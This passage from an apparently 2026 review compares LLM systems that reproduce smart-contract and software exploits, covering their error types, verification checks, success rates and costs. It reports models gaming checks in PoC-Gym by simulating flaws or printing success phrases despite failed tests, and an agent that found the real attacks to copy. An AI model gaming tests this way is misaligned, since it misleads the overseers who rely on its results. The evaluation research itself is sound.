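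*LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which Su and colleagues cite on this subject, uses a similarly broad scheme, under which almost any failure counts as a hallucination. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had six models attempt 230 Python tasks and compared the results with correct code. Of the faults they labelled as hallucinations, 43.53% conflicted with the requirements of the task, 31.91% with general programming knowledge and 24.56% with the particular project. These percentages are mainly of historical interest because the models were weak by current standards. The best, GPT-3.5 Turbo, got about 10% of the tasks right on the first attempt.

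Gao and colleagues' definition is more useful here than their categories, because it separates what the model made up from its input. The non-existent files in *PentestEval* clearly fit the definition, and so do the function declarations that Claude Sonnet and GLM guessed. The misreading of the "send" function probably fits too, since the attacker's code contradicted the meaning the model gave it. Zhang and colleagues would presumably call this misreading a conflict with the project.

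The "corrected" characters are a borderline case of hallucination, because the model made its input more plausible and less accurate but didn't refer to anything that doesn't exist. Leaving out eight of twelve parameters is better described as a mistake.

The model reproduced exactly what it received, so the lost zero isn't a hallucination. The failures aren't caused by missing preparation either. They might fit the compatibility category, since the code is right and the conditions are wrong, but the model didn't make anything up.

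TxRay's wrong explanations are the hardest errors to classify. An explanation that blames a normal trading fee for a theft is plausible and unsupported, so it fits the definition of hallucination. But the fee was real, and if a human analyst reached the same conclusion, we would call it a mistake. TxRay's challenger agent also often rejects drafts for speculative wording. These are easier to classify, because a draft that presents a guess as a guess lacks the confidence that Gao and colleagues associate with hallucination.

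On this reading, hallucination explains only a small part of TracExp's final failures. Timeouts, missing steps and broken test runs caused 113 of the 157 failures. About 13 more involved wrongly encoded parameters, and Su and colleagues imply that the decompiler caused all of these. If so, the model might have caused the remaining failures, roughly 31 or 20% of the total, though obfuscation explains some of them. These figures cover only the errors that remained after repair, and the model probably caused most of the faults in the first drafts.

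### What newer models have changed

The evidence on newer models is indirect, because none of these studies ran successive generations of a model on the same recorded attacks. It suggests that badly formed code has become rare but some other errors persist.

*SCDBench* (2026) tested how well recent models turn compiled smart contracts back into source code, a task close to the one TracExp gives its model. Among the programs by Claude Opus 4.7 that didn't compile, five had syntax errors and 34 contained an invalid address. For GPT-5.3-Codex, one had a syntax error and 67 contained an invalid address. One round of repair fixed 24 of the 34 programs with invalid addresses by Opus and 58 of the 67 by GPT-5.3-Codex.

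An Ethereum address has 40 hexadecimal digits, and the pattern of capital letters in it can serve as a checksum, so one wrong character is enough for the compiler to reject it. The counts don't show whether the models miscopied the addresses or wrote them in the wrong format, but they suggest that models still have trouble with long strings of characters that have no obvious meaning, as they did in the DualPool case and in *PentestEval*.

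*PentestEval* is less informative about current models than its date suggests. Yang and colleagues revised the paper in August 2026, but they tested models from 2025 or earlier. The newer models they tested weren't consistently better. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.72 for syntax, while the much newer Claude 3.7 scored 0.61, and both scored 0.11 for achieving the intended effect. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.40 on that measure.

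Within five attempts, the same models repaired 62% of a set of 36 exploits with syntax errors. TracExp's loop, which used GPT-5 and also allowed five attempts at syntax repair, fixed about 91%. The newer model may partly explain the higher rate, but the programming languages and kinds of error also differed.

Models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and the rate of this well-studied error has hardly changed since 2024. Packages are libraries of ready-made code that a program downloads by name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models and found that the share of package names that were invented ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. In an earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues, the best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%, and commercial models averaged 5.2%.

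The best of the five therefore does almost exactly as well as the best model of 2024. The other four do worse, though still slightly better than the old average for commercial models. Two of the five are small, inexpensive models, and stronger models have appeared since. The result may also overstate the problem for rebuilt attacks, because a model that recommends a package has to recall its name, whereas TracExp's model receives the contracts and addresses it needs.

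There is less evidence on semantic drift and wrong explanations. The choice of model matters for semantic drift, since TracExp's success rate fell when Su and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with other models, but they didn't compare older and newer versions from the same developer. Better code-writing alone won't fix the failures caused by an incomplete record, because the model also has to notice that a transaction is missing and find it.

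## How does running the program expose the errors, and when does it mislead?

A compiler catches syntax errors and reports where they are. Semantic drift and wrong explanations are harder to catch because the program still compiles and runs. To find them, a system has to check whether the program finished without an error, whether it produced the recorded outcome, and whether it did so for the right reason, which is the hardest to check.

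### Compiling and finishing

When a draft doesn't compile, TracExp sends the model the program and the compiler's error messages, and the model returns a corrected version. The request leaves out earlier attempts, which keeps it short and cheap. Su and colleagues found that most attacks needed only one correction.

Once the program compiles, it runs on the forked chain, where the copied contracts enforce their usual rules. If the program tries to spend tokens it doesn't have, the token contract cancels the transaction, and the testing tool reports which call failed. The model didn't write those contracts, so its misunderstandings can't affect how they respond.

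A run may finish without an error but achieve nothing, as would happen if the program made no calls.

### Did the money move?

TracExp's success check therefore compares balances. For an account a and an asset t, such as a particular token, it uses the change

Δ(a,t) = balance after − balance before.

TracExp works out these changes from the original attack's trace. It reads token transfers from the events that contracts log, and transfers of the blockchain's own currency from the calls that carry it. The test program records balances before and after its own run, and passes if it reproduces the unintended transfer seen in the original attack.

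Suppose an attacker started with 1,000 tokens and ended with 51,000. Two rebuilt programs both compile and run to the end without an error, with these results (all figures are invented):

| | Balance before | Balance after | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded attack | 1,000 | 51,000 | +50,000 |
| Program A | 1,000 | 940 | −60 |
| Program B | 1,000 | 51,000 | +50,000 |

Program A makes the same kinds of trade as the attacker, but in an order that doesn't trigger the flaw, so it only loses 60 tokens in fees. It fails the check, and Program B passes. The check has to subtract the starting balance because the test gives the attacker money to begin with. Program A ends with 940 tokens, which would look like a profit if the check used only the final balance.

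Program B could pass even if its calls differed from the attacker's. Su and colleagues deliberately treat a program that reproduces the transfer as correct, even if low-level details differ. Many such differences are harmless, so a stricter rule would reject good programs. But the check can't show why the money moved. The paper also doesn't state how closely the amounts must match.

The check has to examine the right account's balance. TracExp starts with the attacker's contract and the account that sent the transaction. If neither made a significant gain, it presumes the account with the largest net gain was the beneficiary. This should work for most thefts, but not for an attack that only freezes other people's assets, since nobody gains. TxRay's definition of an attack covers that kind of damage.

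The model doesn't write the balance check, so it can't write one that always passes. But the attack code could still create a false gain by using the testing tool's ability to assign money to any account, which TracExp uses to fund the attacker at the start. Su and colleagues report no case of this.

### Finding where a run went wrong

If a program fails the balance check, TracExp compares its trace with the original. A line-by-line comparison would produce many false alarms, because the program's new contracts have new addresses and some calls may come in a different order without affecting the result.

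TracExp first pairs the contracts in the two traces by order of appearance. Around the point where the new run reported an error, it then looks for the two calls that match most closely in the contract called and the values passed. The model receives both calls, the attacker's and its own program's, and revises the code.

This is how the loop corrected the program that sent tokens to the attacker's account instead of an exchange's pool. The pool's rejection showed where to look, and the matching call in the original trace showed where the tokens should have gone. A program like A in the example would presumably be harder to repair because it fails without reporting an error.

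TracExp allows three rounds of this kind of repair. Fixing the program's behaviour can introduce a new syntax error, so each round includes up to three more attempts to make the program compile.

### What the repairs achieved

Su and colleagues measured the effect of each kind of repair with an ablation study, which removes parts of a system to see how much they contribute. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

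| Repairs in use | Programs that reproduced the attack | Share of all 321 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 12.15% |
| Syntax only | about 153 | about 47.6% |
| Syntax and behaviour | 164 | about 51% |

Syntax repair multiplied the number of successes by 3.92. About half of the programs that needed repair reproduced the attack as soon as they compiled, so their attack logic was already correct.

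Behaviour repair added 3.43 percentage points, or about 11 attacks. Before it began, about 126 programs compiled but didn't reproduce the attack, so it fixed roughly 9% of them. That figure understates how well the model repairs code, because 92 of the 115 programs that still failed either lacked a preparatory step or failed when the test run broke down, and correcting the attack code probably wouldn't have helped them. Without those 92, the model fixed about a third of the roughly 34 programs with faults it might have been able to fix.

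By either count, the loop detects semantic drift far more often than it corrects it. Detection is still useful because it keeps TracExp from presenting a faulty program as a successful reproduction and lets a specialist see which programs need work.

The loop did better on the easier set of 38 attacks that Su and colleagues used to compare TracExp with other systems. About 32 of the programs compiled. Of these, 25 worked as soon as they compiled and 30 worked in the end, so behaviour repair seems to have fixed around five of the seven that didn't work at first.

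Repair accounts for about two-thirds of TracExp's average cost of seven cents per attack, and the cost rises when the model keeps failing to correct a program's behaviour.

### Checks based on an explanation

A balance check can't show which of two explanations of an attack is right if both predict the same transfer. TxRay's checks go further because its agents derive them from the explanation of each attack. Some checks must hold before the attack starts. For example, the pool the attacker will drain must have money in it. The others concern the result. The checks identify the victim's contracts by address but refer to the attacker only as a role, so they don't depend on the real attacker's accounts.

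In the PRXVT case, the attacker passed the same deposit receipt through a series of accounts and claimed a reward at each one. TxRay wrote three strict checks for it:

- The stolen token must be the same as in the real attack.
- The total amount on deposit must stay the same while the rewards drain away.
- An account that has never made a deposit must be able to claim a reward.

Two looser checks required the attacker's holdings to rise and the reward pool to shrink. A program that stole other people's deposits could have passed both, and its profit would have been in the right token, but it would have failed the check on total deposits.

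TxRay leaves out details unrelated to the flaw, such as timing and transaction fees. A check on profit can require an amount close to what the real attack made, so that a trivial gain isn't enough.

Wang and colleagues recorded how often TxRay's agents rejected each other's work in the test on 114 attacks. The challenger agent, which reviews explanations, rejected at most four drafts for any attack. Besides speculation and unknown facts, it objected to claims that the trace didn't support (7%) and accounts that left out a stage of the attack (4%).

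The agent that reviews the finished programs rejected at most four drafts per attack, and no more than two in at least 90% of cases. Apart from copying from the attacker and failed success checks, the main reason for rejection was that a program didn't run on a forked chain or replaced real contracts with stand-ins (16%). A stand-in behaves however its author wrote it, so exploiting one doesn't show that the real contract can be exploited.

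These rates measure how often the agents objected, not how many errors they missed, though the live trial gives some idea of that. TxRay completed 19 programs, including those for the Dragun69 and Truebit thefts, which it had explained wrongly. By design, TxRay completes a program only when the program passes all the checks. But in those two cases the checks came from wrong explanations, so passing them showed only that each program was consistent with its explanation.

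Running the program on a forked chain should have shown that the access-control theory of the Balancer attack was wrong. But this test won't catch every wrong theory, because a program built on one can still happen to work.

One of the simpler, single-agent versions of TxRay made the opposite error. It correctly explained a theft from a project called DMi, but its program didn't run.

In the main test, Wang and colleagues had two professional security researchers judge which explanations were right. The researchers reviewed every report independently, then compared their assessments.

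### Checks for other kinds of software

Most software flaws don't change a public balance, so systems that reproduce them need some other sign of success.

*A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. The system has no recorded attack to follow, so a program can fail because of a wrong plan as well as wrong code. After each failure, a language model scores the plan and the code. If the plan looks sound, the system repairs or rewrites the code. Otherwise, it makes a new plan.

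On 387 flaws in JavaScript packages, the system succeeded in 82.9% of cases. When the researchers replaced the scoring with simple retries and removed its memory of earlier attempts, the rate fell to 59.7%. That 23.2-point drop is much larger than the 3.43 points TracExp gained from behaviour repair. One likely reason is that TracExp starts from an attack that worked, so its model has little planning to get wrong.

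In one example, the first program reached the vulnerable code but didn't trigger the flaw. The second couldn't find the package it was supposed to attack, and the next two stalled on problems with the test environment. The fifth succeeded after the system switched to an environment that was already set up. Much of what the loop corrected in this case was unrelated to the vulnerability.

The system checks each run in up to three steps. The first rejects programs that crash, time out or exit with an error. The second searches the output for evidence of success, such as a fixed phrase that the program itself prints. If the result is still unclear, a language model reads the output and judges whether it is convincing evidence that the exploit worked.

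Without the model judge, the success rate fell to 75.2%, a difference of about 30 programs. Liu and colleagues conclude that the judge recognizes genuine successes that a keyword search misses. That is plausible, but an overly lenient judge would also raise the rate. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the researchers count a program as successful if it passes the system's own checks.

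Three security professionals also rated 100 of the successful programs on readability, reusability and professionalism, but not on whether the exploits worked. The programs scored slightly better on average than ones written by people.

Liu and colleagues set a stricter standard at the start of their paper, writing that a genuine exploit should fail on a repaired version of the software. Their introduction also mentions testing for this, but none of the three layers they describe includes such a test.

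*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) bases its test on that comparison. It contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 software projects, mainly written in C and C++. An AI agent receives the unpatched code and a description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The researchers compile the software with sanitizers, extra checks that stop a program and report an error when it misuses memory. An input passes only if it causes such a crash before the fix and not after it.

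In this design, the agent supplies only an input and the evidence comes from the software under test, so the agent can't pass by printing a success message. Testing the repaired version also helps confirm that the crash comes from the intended flaw, because an input that triggered an unrelated flaw would usually crash both versions.

The comparison works best when a fix repairs one flaw completely. If a fix repaired two flaws, an input that triggered the wrong one could still pass, so the researchers removed cases whose fix notes mentioned more than one problem. They also ran a known crashing input on both versions to confirm that each case worked as intended.

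If a fix is incomplete, a good reproduction may also crash the repaired version and count as a failure. Wang, Shi and colleagues analysed inputs that crashed repaired or current versions and found 17 inadequate fixes and 10 previously unreported flaws.

CyberGym's test works well for memory errors because they cause crashes. When the Balancer contract rounded in the wrong direction, it carried out the trades as written without crashing, and the harm showed up only in the balances. Neither TracExp nor TxRay tests its programs against a repaired contract, so the blockchain results lack this kind of evidence that a program used the right flaw.

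### Passing without using the flaw

*PoC-Gym* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) measured how often programs pass their checks without running the vulnerable code. It tested three models on 20 known vulnerabilities in real Java projects: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model. Each model received the project's code and a description of the flaw, and had up to ten rounds to write a working exploit.

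To pass, a program had to finish normally and print a set phrase. The instructions told the model to have the program print the phrase only after confirming that the exploit had had a real effect. In some runs, the model also received a possible route through the code to the flaw, suggested by another tool, and the program had to reach the end of it.

The researchers then ran every passing program again, recorded which lines of code it used, and compared those lines with the known location of the flaw. The counts in the first two rows were calculated from the percentages.

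| | Runs | Passed | Reached the vulnerable code | False passes, as a share of all passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suggested route | 60 | 52 | 22 | 58% |
| Suggested route | 278 | 64 | 43 | 33% |
| All runs | 338 | 116 | 65 | 44% |

Ranking the models by the initial check would also have put the worst one first. Without a suggested route, gpt-oss-20b passed on 18 of the 20 vulnerabilities, but only five of its programs reached the flaw. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 each passed on 17, and eight and nine of their programs, respectively, reached it.

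Gezgin and colleagues examined the false passes by hand and found that some programs simulated the flaw. One of the 20 vulnerabilities is in plexus-archiver, a library for unpacking archive files. For that one, a model wrote its own unpacking routine with the same weakness and attacked that, so the library's routine never ran.

Other programs hard-coded the result. In an exploit for Apache Dubbo, a framework that connects services over a network, the model wrote an imitation of the component that was supposed to run the attacker's script. Another Dubbo program tested whether the exploit had worked but could print the success phrase even if the test failed. The code included a comment that reaching that point was good enough.

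In another case, the program did produce the effect that the check tests for, but it used the library's ordinary features and contained no attack. A different program tried one function after another, chosen by name, in case one triggered the flaw.

Some false passes began with bad guidance. For hutool, a collection of Java tools, the suggested route led to code unrelated to the flaw, so the program passed the check but missed the vulnerability. Similarly, TxRay's programs for Dragun69 and Truebit passed checks based on wrong explanations.

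False passes may also come more quickly than real ones. In the paper's counts for each vulnerability, Claude Sonnet 4 without a suggested route took a median of three rounds to reach its nine false passes and six to reach its eight real ones. Seventeen cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a difference is plausible because simulating a flaw is often easier than exploiting it. The loop stops at the first pass, so a false pass also ends the search for a real one.

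Requiring the program to follow a suggested route seems to reduce false successes. If we count each model's attempts on each vulnerability as one case, false successes fell from 30 without a route to 10 with one, while real successes went from 22 to 21. The comparison is imperfect because models with a suggested route had up to five separate runs per vulnerability. They also received more information and faced a stricter check, and the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered.

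Even the total of 65 may be too high, because a program counts as reaching the flaw if it runs any line of the vulnerable function, whether or not an attack takes place there. CyberGym also tests exploits on repaired versions of the software. Gezgin and colleagues didn't do this, although the collection includes a repaired version of each project.

The 44% false-pass rate applies to these models, all from 2025, and to programs that report their own success. It doesn't apply to TracExp, which uses conventional software to compare the balances. False passes are more of a concern for Liu and colleagues' system, because a program that simulated a flaw, finished normally and printed the expected phrase would pass the first two layers of checks and might never reach the model judge.

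TxRay is less vulnerable to misleading results than that system, but more vulnerable than TracExp. Its agents write both the checks and the programs, but the programs have to run against the real contracts, and a separate agent looks for any stand-ins used in their place.

### Models that grade programs

Wang and colleagues built an evaluator, also made of language models, to compare TxRay's programs with those in the volunteer archive DeFiHackLabs. Three agents run each program, inspect its code and output, and answer nine questions about it. Another agent collects the answers and, where they differ, prompts the three to defend or change their views until they agree.

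Some of the questions have clear factual answers. All 105 TxRay programs in the comparison compiled and passed their tests on a forked chain. Two of the volunteers' programs failed to run, which the researchers confirmed by rerunning them.

Checking whether a program tests for success is almost as easy. All 105 of TxRay's programs do, compared with three of the volunteers'. A typical DeFiHackLabs program prints the balances before and after the attack and leaves the reader to judge whether it succeeded. This works for someone studying one program, but an automatic test of the whole archive would mostly show which programs finish without an error.

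Other questions require judgement, such as whether a program avoids values specific to the attacker. The evaluator passed 53 of TxRay's programs and 14 of the volunteers' on that question. It can take a good understanding of the attack to tell whether the attacker chose a number in the exploit or the contract requires it.

TxRay's own reviewing agent and the evaluator seem to disagree about values that the attacker chose. The reviewing agent often rejects drafts for containing them, yet it accepted all 105 of these programs, and the evaluator found such values in 52. The reviewing agent may have missed them, or it may apply a looser standard.

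Agreement among the evaluator's three agents is also weaker evidence than agreement among three people who work separately. Language models often make similar mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer, and agents that negotiate can agree on the wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues give two reasons to trust the evaluator. First, they adapted its method from CodeVisionary, an earlier system whose scores for generated code matched human ratings more closely than those of competing methods. Second, they checked 20 cases themselves and agreed with the evaluator's score in every one.

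Twenty cases are too few to rule out a moderate error rate. If the evaluator were wrong in 14% of cases, a random sample of 20 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time. The people who did the checking had also helped build the system, and they don't report whether they had already seen the evaluator's answers.

An error rate of 14% would affect about 15 of the 105 cases. TxRay leads the volunteers by 39 cases on attacker-specific values, so its lead would probably remain despite errors on that scale, but the figure of 53 could be several programs too high or too low.

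## How often does it work, and how much does the record help?

Su and colleagues report that TracExp produced programs for 93% of the attacks. Of the programs that compiled, 58.78% were "directly verifiable", meaning that they reproduced the attack. Overall, TracExp reproduced 51% of the attacks. Multiplying the two percentages gives about 55%, which is too high because some programs did not compile.

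| Stage | Attacks | Share of the previous stage | Share of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks tested | 321 | | 100% |
| TracExp produced a readable program | 300 | 93.46% | 93.46% |
| The program compiled | 279 | 93.00% | 86.92% |
| The program reproduced the attack | 164 | 58.78% | 51.09% |

An investigator with a newly recorded attack can't know in advance whether the program will compile, so 51% is the best guide to what to expect.

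The rate stayed within about four points of 49% across kinds of attack. TracExp did better, at 64.29%, on attacks in which the thief used no contract of their own. That figure comes from few cases, because these attacks make up less than a tenth of incidents and the percentage would fit 9 successes in 14 or 18 in 28.

An attack cost seven cents and took 255 seconds on average, though a typical one was quicker. Half of the traces took under three seconds to process, but a few very long ones, some of which hit the ten-minute limit, raised the average processing time to 67 seconds. The model's part, including the test runs, took a median of 104 seconds. Su and colleagues ran GPT-5 at its "minimal" reasoning setting, which limits how much it reasons before answering, so the results reflect a cheap configuration and don't show the most GPT-5 could do.

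In August 2025, the researchers also entered 33 of TracExp's programs in a contest run by DeFiHackLabs, the volunteer archive. The programs reproduced attacks that had no public proof of concept. They took two days to contribute, made up 38% of that month's submissions and earned $900. According to the paper, the most active human contributor submitted 25 in the whole month. The contest is good evidence that people can use the output, but it doesn't show how often TracExp succeeds, because the researchers chose which programs to enter.

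### TxRay's results

Wang and colleagues began with 120 incidents from DeFiHackLabs, dated October 2024 to November 2025. They dropped six that fell outside their "anyone-can-take" definition. Five were thefts by a project's insiders, and the sixth was the theft from the exchange Bybit. TxRay correctly explained 105 of the remaining 114 incidents and wrote a working program for each of those 105, a success rate of 92%.

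TxRay's median cost was $3.16 for the explanation and $1.25 for the program, and the most expensive program cost $9.38. That makes it roughly 60 times as expensive as TracExp, though still cheap compared with a specialist's time.

In the 62-day live trial, TxRay correctly explained 17 of 20 attacks and produced a working program for each of those 17. The median time from public alert to finished program was 59 minutes.

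Wang and colleagues also compared TxRay's speed with that of human experts. For attacks where the first alert gave no cause, they searched the replies for the first correct explanation, and found one for 13 attacks. TxRay reached the right explanation sooner in eight of the 13, with a median lead of 192 minutes. The experts were first in three, by at most 15 minutes. In the other two, TxRay finished first but didn't find the cause.

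This comparison somewhat favors TxRay. It measures the time to an explanation, not to a program. It excludes five of the 20 attacks because their alerts already included an explanation, so human analysts had presumably finished before TxRay started. It also wouldn't have counted an expert who posted elsewhere or told the developers privately. Six of TxRay's eight wins involved thefts of less than $125,000, which analysts may not have hurried to explain. When thieves took $4.2 million from Makina Finance, an expert posted the cause within 49 minutes, three minutes before TxRay.

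Even so, a system that explains most attacks within an hour, at any time of day, would be useful to defenders. Small projects would probably benefit most, because there may be nobody else investigating their losses.

### Why 92% and 51% can't be compared

TxRay didn't necessarily do a better job than TracExp on the same task, because the two teams measured different things.

TracExp's programs only had to reproduce the original transfer. TxRay also had to explain the attack correctly, which made its test harder in that respect.

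Its task was easier in other respects, because it could search for transactions that its users hadn't supplied. TracExp succeeded on 164 of 229 attacks, or 72%, if we exclude the 92 on which it failed because of missing preparatory steps or broken test runs.

TxRay also used a slightly newer model than TracExp, GPT-5.1 at a medium reasoning setting, and spent far more time and money on each attack. Volunteers had already reproduced every attack in TxRay's test set, but only 176 of the 321 in TracExp's. This difference probably matters least, since Su and colleagues report that TracExp did about equally well with and without a public proof of concept.

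A fair comparison would run both systems on the same attacks with the same model and budget, and neither paper includes one.

### Taking the record away

Both systems always had the record, so their success rates don't show how much it helped. Two researchers at the investment firm a16z accidentally found some evidence on this.

Park and Gleason's *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?* tests GPT-5.4 as a coding agent on 20 past Ethereum attacks from DeFiHackLabs, all of which involved price manipulation. Many financial contracts calculate an asset's price from the balances in a trading pool, and a large enough trade can briefly distort that price. The agent was told which contract to examine, at what point in the chain's history, and that the flaw involved a price, but it had to work out the rest. An exploit counted as a success if it made more than $100 on a forked chain.

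The agent succeeded on 10 of the 20 attacks. Park and Gleason then discovered that it had found the real attacks and used them as a reference. After they blocked its access to them, it succeeded on 2.

A drop of eight cases in 20 is unlikely to be chance and suggests that the record made a large difference. But the researchers hadn't planned the comparison, and it covers only one kind of attack. They don't report how many of the ten successes depended on the real attack. The isolated agent also lost access to other outside information, which may explain part of the drop.

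Park and Gleason next gave the isolated agent written guidance on how such attacks work, and it succeeded on 14 of the 20. They had distilled this guidance from the same 20 incidents, and they present the result as an upper limit. It doesn't show how much the guidance would help with an attack they hadn't studied.

The failures help explain why a record is so useful. In every failed case, the agent correctly identified the flaw but couldn't turn it into a profitable attack. In one, it put together most of the steps, then considered each lending market separately and decided that none would repay the cost. The real thief had drawn on several markets together. In another, the agent found the right strategy but underestimated the profit and gave up.

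An investigator with the record doesn't face these questions, because the ledger already answers them.

### Starting from the code

Other systems try to write an exploit without a recorded attack. *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) tests one such system, A1, on 36 past attacks. A1's agent receives a contract's address and a point in the chain's history. It reads the contract's source code and stored data, and can test up to five programs on a forked chain. The researchers ran each of six models twice on every attack, for a total of 432 runs.

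At least one model succeeded on 26 of the 36 attacks. The best model, OpenAI's o3-pro, succeeded on 18 with one run and 23 with two, or 64% of all 36. Gervais and Zhou's main table gives o3-pro a success rate of 88.5% because it counts only the 26 attacks that some model solved. The programs for five of those 26 made almost no money. The researchers checked these by hand and found that they used the flaw, though with a different strategy from the real attack.

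Su and colleagues ran TracExp on the same collection, plus two attacks that A1's developers had excluded. TracExp reproduced 30 of the 38 attacks (79%) at an average cost of 4.3 cents. Su and colleagues put A1's cost at 11 to 19 cents with a model priced like GPT-5. Gervais and Zhou's own average for that model is 56 cents a run, and o3-pro cost $3.59. TracExp is cheaper than A1 by any of these figures.

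TracExp's lead over A1 in success rate is much smaller than the gap in the a16z test. TracExp also used a newer model than A1 did, so the record may not account for all of the lead. But A1 had two runs per model and only needed to make a profit, not match the original theft. The attacks were relatively easy, since TracExp needed only about 60% of its usual time and money for them. The record probably helps more when an attack has many interdependent steps, as in the a16z test, than when a capable model can work out the attack from the code.

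Su and colleagues didn't compare TracExp with two other systems that start from code, ReX and *PoCo*.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt to Pwn*, built ReX to measure how well five models write exploits. The models receive a contract's source code and information about where the flaw is. On about 38 contracts from real attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced four working exploits, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 produced one each, and the paper credits the other two models with none. To count as working, an exploit only had to break a general safety rule, such as the rule that strangers can't create tokens. For a contract called TSURUWrapper, the model's program only created unbacked tokens, while an expert's program also sold them.

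The same models did far better on simple teaching examples, of which Gemini 2.5 Pro exploited 73 of 114, or 64%. Xiao and colleagues report 67.3%, which is the average of its rates for eight kinds of flaw, unweighted by the number of contracts in each. They conclude that the models can handle flaws within a single contract but are weak on attacks that involve several contracts.

The surrounding system also seems to matter. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 12 of 36 real attacks when it ran in A1, where the agent could look up a contract's stored data and test programs against the forked chain. The two sets of attacks differ, so the comparison is rough.

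*PoCo* adds a written description of the flaw. It tested three models on each of 23 flaws that auditors had reported, for 69 runs. In 50 of these, the program compiled and passed its own tests. The researchers then ran those programs against the developers' repaired version of the contract, where a genuine exploit should fail, and this confirmed 32 of them. Six more couldn't run on the repaired code, so the researchers confirmed them by hand. The other 12, nearly a quarter of the 50, didn't demonstrate the flaw.

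For nine of the flaws, *PoCo* also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 three versions of the description, each with a different amount of information.

| Description of the flaw | Typical length | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of the problem | 30 words | 1 of 9 |
| Plus the cause and the relevant code | 196 words | 3 of 9 |
| Plus the steps of an attack | 462 words | 5 of 9 |

The a16z test showed the same pattern, but here the researchers planned the comparison. Nine flaws is a very small sample, though, and more detail didn't always help. For one flaw, the agent succeeded with the two shorter descriptions and failed with the longest, because it treated matching an exact number from the scenario as a requirement.

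The table below gives the best single model's result for each system.

| System | Starting point | Model | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracExp | Recorded attack | GPT-5 | 30 of 38 |
| A1 | Code | o3-pro | 23 of 36 |
| *PoCo* | Code and an auditor's description | o3 | 14 of 23 |
| ReX | Code and the location of the flaw | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 of about 38 |

Only TracExp and A1 were tested on the same set of attacks, and each system defines success differently. The *PoCo* count includes only programs confirmed automatically using the repaired contracts.

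The more recent *EvoPoC* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports reproducing 85 of 88 past attacks, or 97%, without using the record, a much higher rate than any of these. The system combines a contract's code with a structured collection of knowledge from audit reports and earlier exploits. Liang, Chen and colleagues state that they kept the test attacks out of the collection, which makes this a better test of general guidance than the a16z one.

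In one example from the paper, the researchers gave GPT-5 a contract from a real price-manipulation attack five times. It spotted the flaw every time but never produced a working program. When they added the collection's entries on that type of contract and attack, it succeeded in four of five attempts. If the 97% holds up on other attacks, knowledge of how similar thefts worked can largely replace the record of the theft itself. The record would still be necessary to establish what a particular thief did.

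### Newer models without the record

Most of these figures come from models released in 2025. *CyberChainBench*, published in June 2026, tested newer models on 200 past attacks from DeFiHackLabs. The researchers told the agents which function contained the flaw and what type of flaw it was, but withheld the attack transactions. Each agent had 30 minutes per case.

For each attack, the benchmark divides the agent's profit by the real attacker's, caps the result at 100% and averages over all the cases. It doesn't report a success rate, so an average of 40% could mean that the agent fully reproduced 40% of the attacks, or that it made part of the profit in many more.

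| Model | Average share of the attacker's profit | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.7% | $2.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.3% | $3.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.3% | $4.45 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.6% | $0.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.2% | $14.92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.5% | $0.34 |

The score more than doubled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. On the hardest attacks, those estimated to take over two hours to write, GPT-5.2 recovered nothing, while GPT-5.4 averaged 30.7%. GPT-5.5 did only slightly better than GPT-5.4 overall. Developers have released stronger models since June, so the table probably understates what agents can now do from code alone.

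Park and Gleason also used GPT-5.4, which succeeded on only 10% of their attacks without the record. Their rate was probably lower mainly because they chose only price manipulation attacks, which tend to require many steps. Such attacks make up about 23% of the full *CyberChainBench* collection. The benchmark's agents were also told which function was at fault, though finding the flaw wasn't the obstacle for Park and Gleason's agent.

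The table also allows a rough comparison with TxRay, whose attacks came from the same archive. TxRay reproduced 92% of its attacks using GPT-5.1 with the record, while the later GPT-5.2 recovered 17.5% of the profit on average without it. The record can't explain all of the gap, because TxRay is a more elaborate system, it spent over ten times as much per attack, and the two scores measure different things. But the difference is in the same direction as in the a16z test and involves far more attacks.

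### Had the models memorised the attacks?

All of these tests except TxRay's live trial use past incidents, many of which have public write-ups or proofs of concept. If a model saw that material in training, it might recall an exploit instead of working it out, and its success rate would then overstate how well it would do on a new attack.

Su and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation in TracExp's results. They compared 50 of its programs with the most similar public ones and found clear differences in style and structure, and no exact copies. This check would catch only the crudest memorisation, because a model can draw on what it has read without copying it. Stronger evidence is that TracExp did about as well on attacks with no public program to memorise. TracExp also gives its model the attack's logic as pseudocode, so the model needs to rely on memory less than most.

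The dates make it very unlikely that TxRay relied on attacks recalled from training. GPT-5.1's training data ends on 30 September 2024, according to Wang and colleagues, and the earliest incident in their main test is from October 2024. They also switched off the agents' web search. In the live trial, TxRay began work minutes after each alert and succeeded 85% of the time, close to the 92% in the main test.

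The evidence for systems that start from code is weaker. Only five of A1's 36 attacks happened after some of its models' training data ended. Models did solve such attacks, including those on WIFCOIN and PLEDGE, but five cases can't show whether memory helped with the other 31.

*CyberChainBench* compared incidents from before 2025 with later ones. Scores for finding the flaw were 12 to 16 points lower on the later incidents, which suggests that the models remembered some of the older ones. Scores for writing the exploit were only 2 to 6 points lower, with Claude Opus 4.7, for example, falling from 44.9% to 38.8%. *CyberChainBench* suggests that reading about an old attack helps a model name the flaw more than it helps it write new code.

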